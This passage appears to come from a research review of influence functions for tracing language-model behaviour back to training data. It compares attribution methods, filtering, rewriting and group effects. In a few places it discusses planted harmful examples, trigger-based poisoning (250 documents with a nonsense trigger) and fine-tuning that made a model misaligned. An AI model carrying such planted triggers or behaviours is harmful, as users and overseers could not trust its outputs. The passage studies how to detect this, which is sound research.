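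The choice of approximation also matters a lot. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison that the same four researchers ran a year later. With Llama 3 8B, planted harmful examples made up less than 2% of the ten highest-scoring examples from a standard influence function, but 96% of those from LESS, which compares the directions of compressed gradients. When the planted examples taught a triggered behavior instead, the share for LESS fell to 6%, while the researchers' own method, based on internal activity and its gradients, found only relevant examples.

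### A controlled test on pretraining data

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences must have mattered for those questions. Then they ranked a sample of about 5 million sentences by influence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

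The properties were four grammatical patterns, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself" in "The boy hurt himself", and a set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To isolate the property, the researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct version.

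| Property | Top-ten sentences that had it, best method | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% | lower |
| "Himself" and "herself" | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public-domain text | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% | lower |

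For facts, these rates are far above chance, because the sentences about any one fact are a tiny part of the 5 million. K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar, which compresses the gradients and estimates curvature from both the training texts and the test questions, did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Comparing gradients without curvature did worst throughout.

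The word-overlap baseline is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It scores perfectly on "himself" because the pattern is a word. Its poor result on facts comes partly from the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so any sentence about France looks relevant. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

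Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, a model could learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". Of K-FAC's top ten sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these are probably mistakes, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which ranks highly because the scores don't account for gradient length and so favor very short texts.

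But indirect evidence can affect what a model learns. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment on 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing the most influential sentences *without* the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. When Sindlinger and colleagues filtered out the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, accuracy on well-supported facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% in the Wikipedia model. The filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can evidently answer many such questions without having seen both names in the same sentence.

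### Stating a fact and strengthening it

The same gap appears in a much larger model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole corpus of 160 billion tokens. For 5,415 facts, they compared the texts that TrackStar and BM25 ranked highest. They checked whether each text stated the fact, then gave the finished model one training step on that text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

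BM25 was better at finding texts that state a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding texts that make the model more likely to recall it. Many of the influential texts only made a common name or a type of relation more familiar. For example, texts about other American colleges could help a model answer which country Carleton College is in. The gap between stating a fact and influencing its recall narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so for large models, counting statements of a fact may approximate influence better than the small-model results suggest.

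The one-step test measures how another exposure would change the finished model, which may differ from what the original exposure did much earlier in training. But it makes large comparisons practical, and these can overturn results from small ones. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first text that states the fact) fell from 0.40 with 300 distractors per fact to 0.001 with all 19.6 million candidate sentences.

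Which documents to count is even less obvious for reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) calculated how documents totaling 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Mostly different documents influenced the answer to each factual question. But a document that influenced the answer to one simple math question often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same type. Many of the most influential documents demonstrated a procedure, for instance with a formula or code.

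If this is right, most of the relevant exposure comes from worked solutions to other problems, and counting the documents that contain a particular problem and its answer would miss it. But the finding depends on the scores being roughly correct, and there is some reason to doubt them. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues found a document supporting the answer among the top 500 for only 30 to 55% of factual questions.

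### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

If high-scoring examples cause a behavior, removing them should weaken it. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and identified behaviors that emerged, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and several other methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusing harmful requests, targeted removal rarely weakened a behavior more than random removal did, even though only 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid".

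They suspect that the model had learned most of these behaviors before fine-tuning, which only brought out an assistant persona that included them. Training on coding problems alone produced many of the same behaviors. If they are right, no choice of fine-tuning examples could have removed the behaviors, and the failure to remove them is weak evidence against influence scores.

Their control experiment is more informative. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made the model misaligned in general, and used each method to remove half of the data:

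| Method of removal | Bad examples left among 6,000 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Comparing internal activity | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Simple classifier on internal activity | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 163 | 0% |

EK-FAC left fewer bad examples than comparing internal activity did, but twice as much misalignment. If its scores measured each example's effect, it should have removed the most harmful examples first and left less misalignment than expected from the number of bad examples remaining. Differences between training runs could explain part of this result.

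When Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples, the trait fell substantially on every dataset. Concepts made better targets than single answers in these experiments, so one reply to the critics is that they chose the wrong target.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that deleting training examples is the wrong intervention. They studied whether four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters respond to unanswerable questions by stating that there is no answer. From each model's fine-tuning data, they selected the 2.5% of examples with the most positive influence on this behavior and the 2.5% with the most negative. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

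Deletion and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't produce a consistent relation between dose and effect. Rewriting the answers as admissions of ignorance worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Most positive rewritten | Most negative rewritten |
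|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The effects also changed during training. Rewriting the positive examples often caused a large early shift that then faded, while the effect of rewriting the negative ones could build slowly and still be growing late in the run. A researcher who looked at only one checkpoint could easily misjudge which group matters more.

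Answers rewritten to discourage the behavior had the opposite effect, and refusal of harmful requests followed a similar pattern. OLMo 2 7B scored 84% on one safety benchmark after normal training. It scored 42% when Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers of the most positive examples to be compliant, and 63% when they did the same to random examples. Deleting the most positive examples instead left the score at 83%.

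These experiments show that influence can identify questions where the answer makes a difference. In OLMo 2 7B, rewritten examples chosen by negative influence raised the rate by 16 points, compared with 3 points for the same number chosen at random. Most random examples have nothing to do with unanswerable questions, though, so a count of relevant examples might have predicted much of this difference too. The experiments also don't test the original score, because a rewritten answer has a new gradient.

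### When hundreds of examples act together

Most questions about exposure concern groups of documents, so it matters how accurate summed influence scores are. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression on five datasets. They removed groups of up to a quarter of the data, many made up of similar examples to make the test harder. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, but the sums were usually smaller than the actual effects, often by a lot.

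The sums are too small for the same reason that the influence function underestimates repeated texts: removing one copy changes little while the others remain. For *k* identical copies, Koh and colleagues derive a correction that amounts to

actual effect ≈ summed influence / (1 − *k* · *c*)

where *c* is the fraction of the curvature in the relevant direction that one copy provides. If *c* is 1%, the sum is too small by a factor of 1.1 for 10 copies, 2 for 50 copies and 10 for 90 copies.

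Ranking the groups by their sums gives the right order if the factor is similar for all of them or grows with the sum. Otherwise, the order can be wrong. For example, a group with a sum of 10 and *k* · *c* = 0.1 has an effect of 11, while one with a sum of 6 and *k* · *c* = 0.8 has an effect of 30. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the predicted order was wrong, and they couldn't fully explain why the predictions were so accurate on real data. The error should be largest for groups whose content appears nowhere else in the corpus. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents with a nonsense trigger are such a group, so adding up their scores could greatly understate their combined effect.

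When researchers add data instead of removing it, the error reverses and the sum is too large. Two near-duplicates both look valuable, but the second adds little. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct for this with a term for every pair of examples:

effect of removal ≈ sum of scores + ½ · sum over all pairs of their interaction

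The interaction is large and positive when two examples push the model in similar directions. A group of *n* examples has *n*² pairs (counting each order and each example with itself), so the correction grows much faster than the sum of the scores. Suppose every score is 0.001 and every interaction is 0.00001. For 10 examples, the scores add up to 0.01 and the correction is 0.0005. For 250 examples, the scores add up to 0.25 and the correction is 0.31.

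In small models and groups of similar examples, the correction raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. The plain sum's correlation was near zero in some of these settings, so the high correlations found for logistic regression don't hold for all networks.

Heo and colleagues also used the scores to choose 5% of 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 over seven tests, compared with 63.0 for random examples and 66.9 for examples selected with the correction. On grade-school mathematics, the three results were 19, 47 and 53. Simply choosing examples whose internal representations resembled those of the test questions gave 58.

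Sums also tend to be less accurate when the scores within a group vary more, as Choi, Heo and colleagues found in *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) with small classifiers. They got better predictions by dividing the group into clusters and adjusting each cluster's weight. But they measured accuracy against the response that Bae and colleagues defined, not against retraining.

Contrast data is an even harder case for adding up scores, because harmless examples can tie a trait to a trigger only when the training data also includes examples of the trait.

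### Influence against count and share

None of these studies directly tests whether summed influence predicts learning better than a document count or a token share. Koh and colleagues come closest, with two datasets whose examples fall into natural groups. In one, people had written rules that label sentences about chemicals and diseases, and rules that labeled more examples had more influence. In the other, crowdworkers had written pairs of sentences, and the number of examples a worker contributed didn't predict that worker's influence at all. Influence did predict the effect of removing a worker's examples, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86, so a count would presumably have done much worse on this dataset. But both cases used logistic regression, where influence functions work best.

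For language models, a fair comparison would repeat the test that distinguishes count from share, adding summed influence as a third unit. Sindlinger and colleagues explicitly leave open how their results depend on the number of relevant examples and on when the model saw them. The test would also have to account for a practical difference: anyone with the corpus can count documents before training starts, but computing an influence score requires a trained model, so influence is easier to use for explaining a result than for forecasting one.
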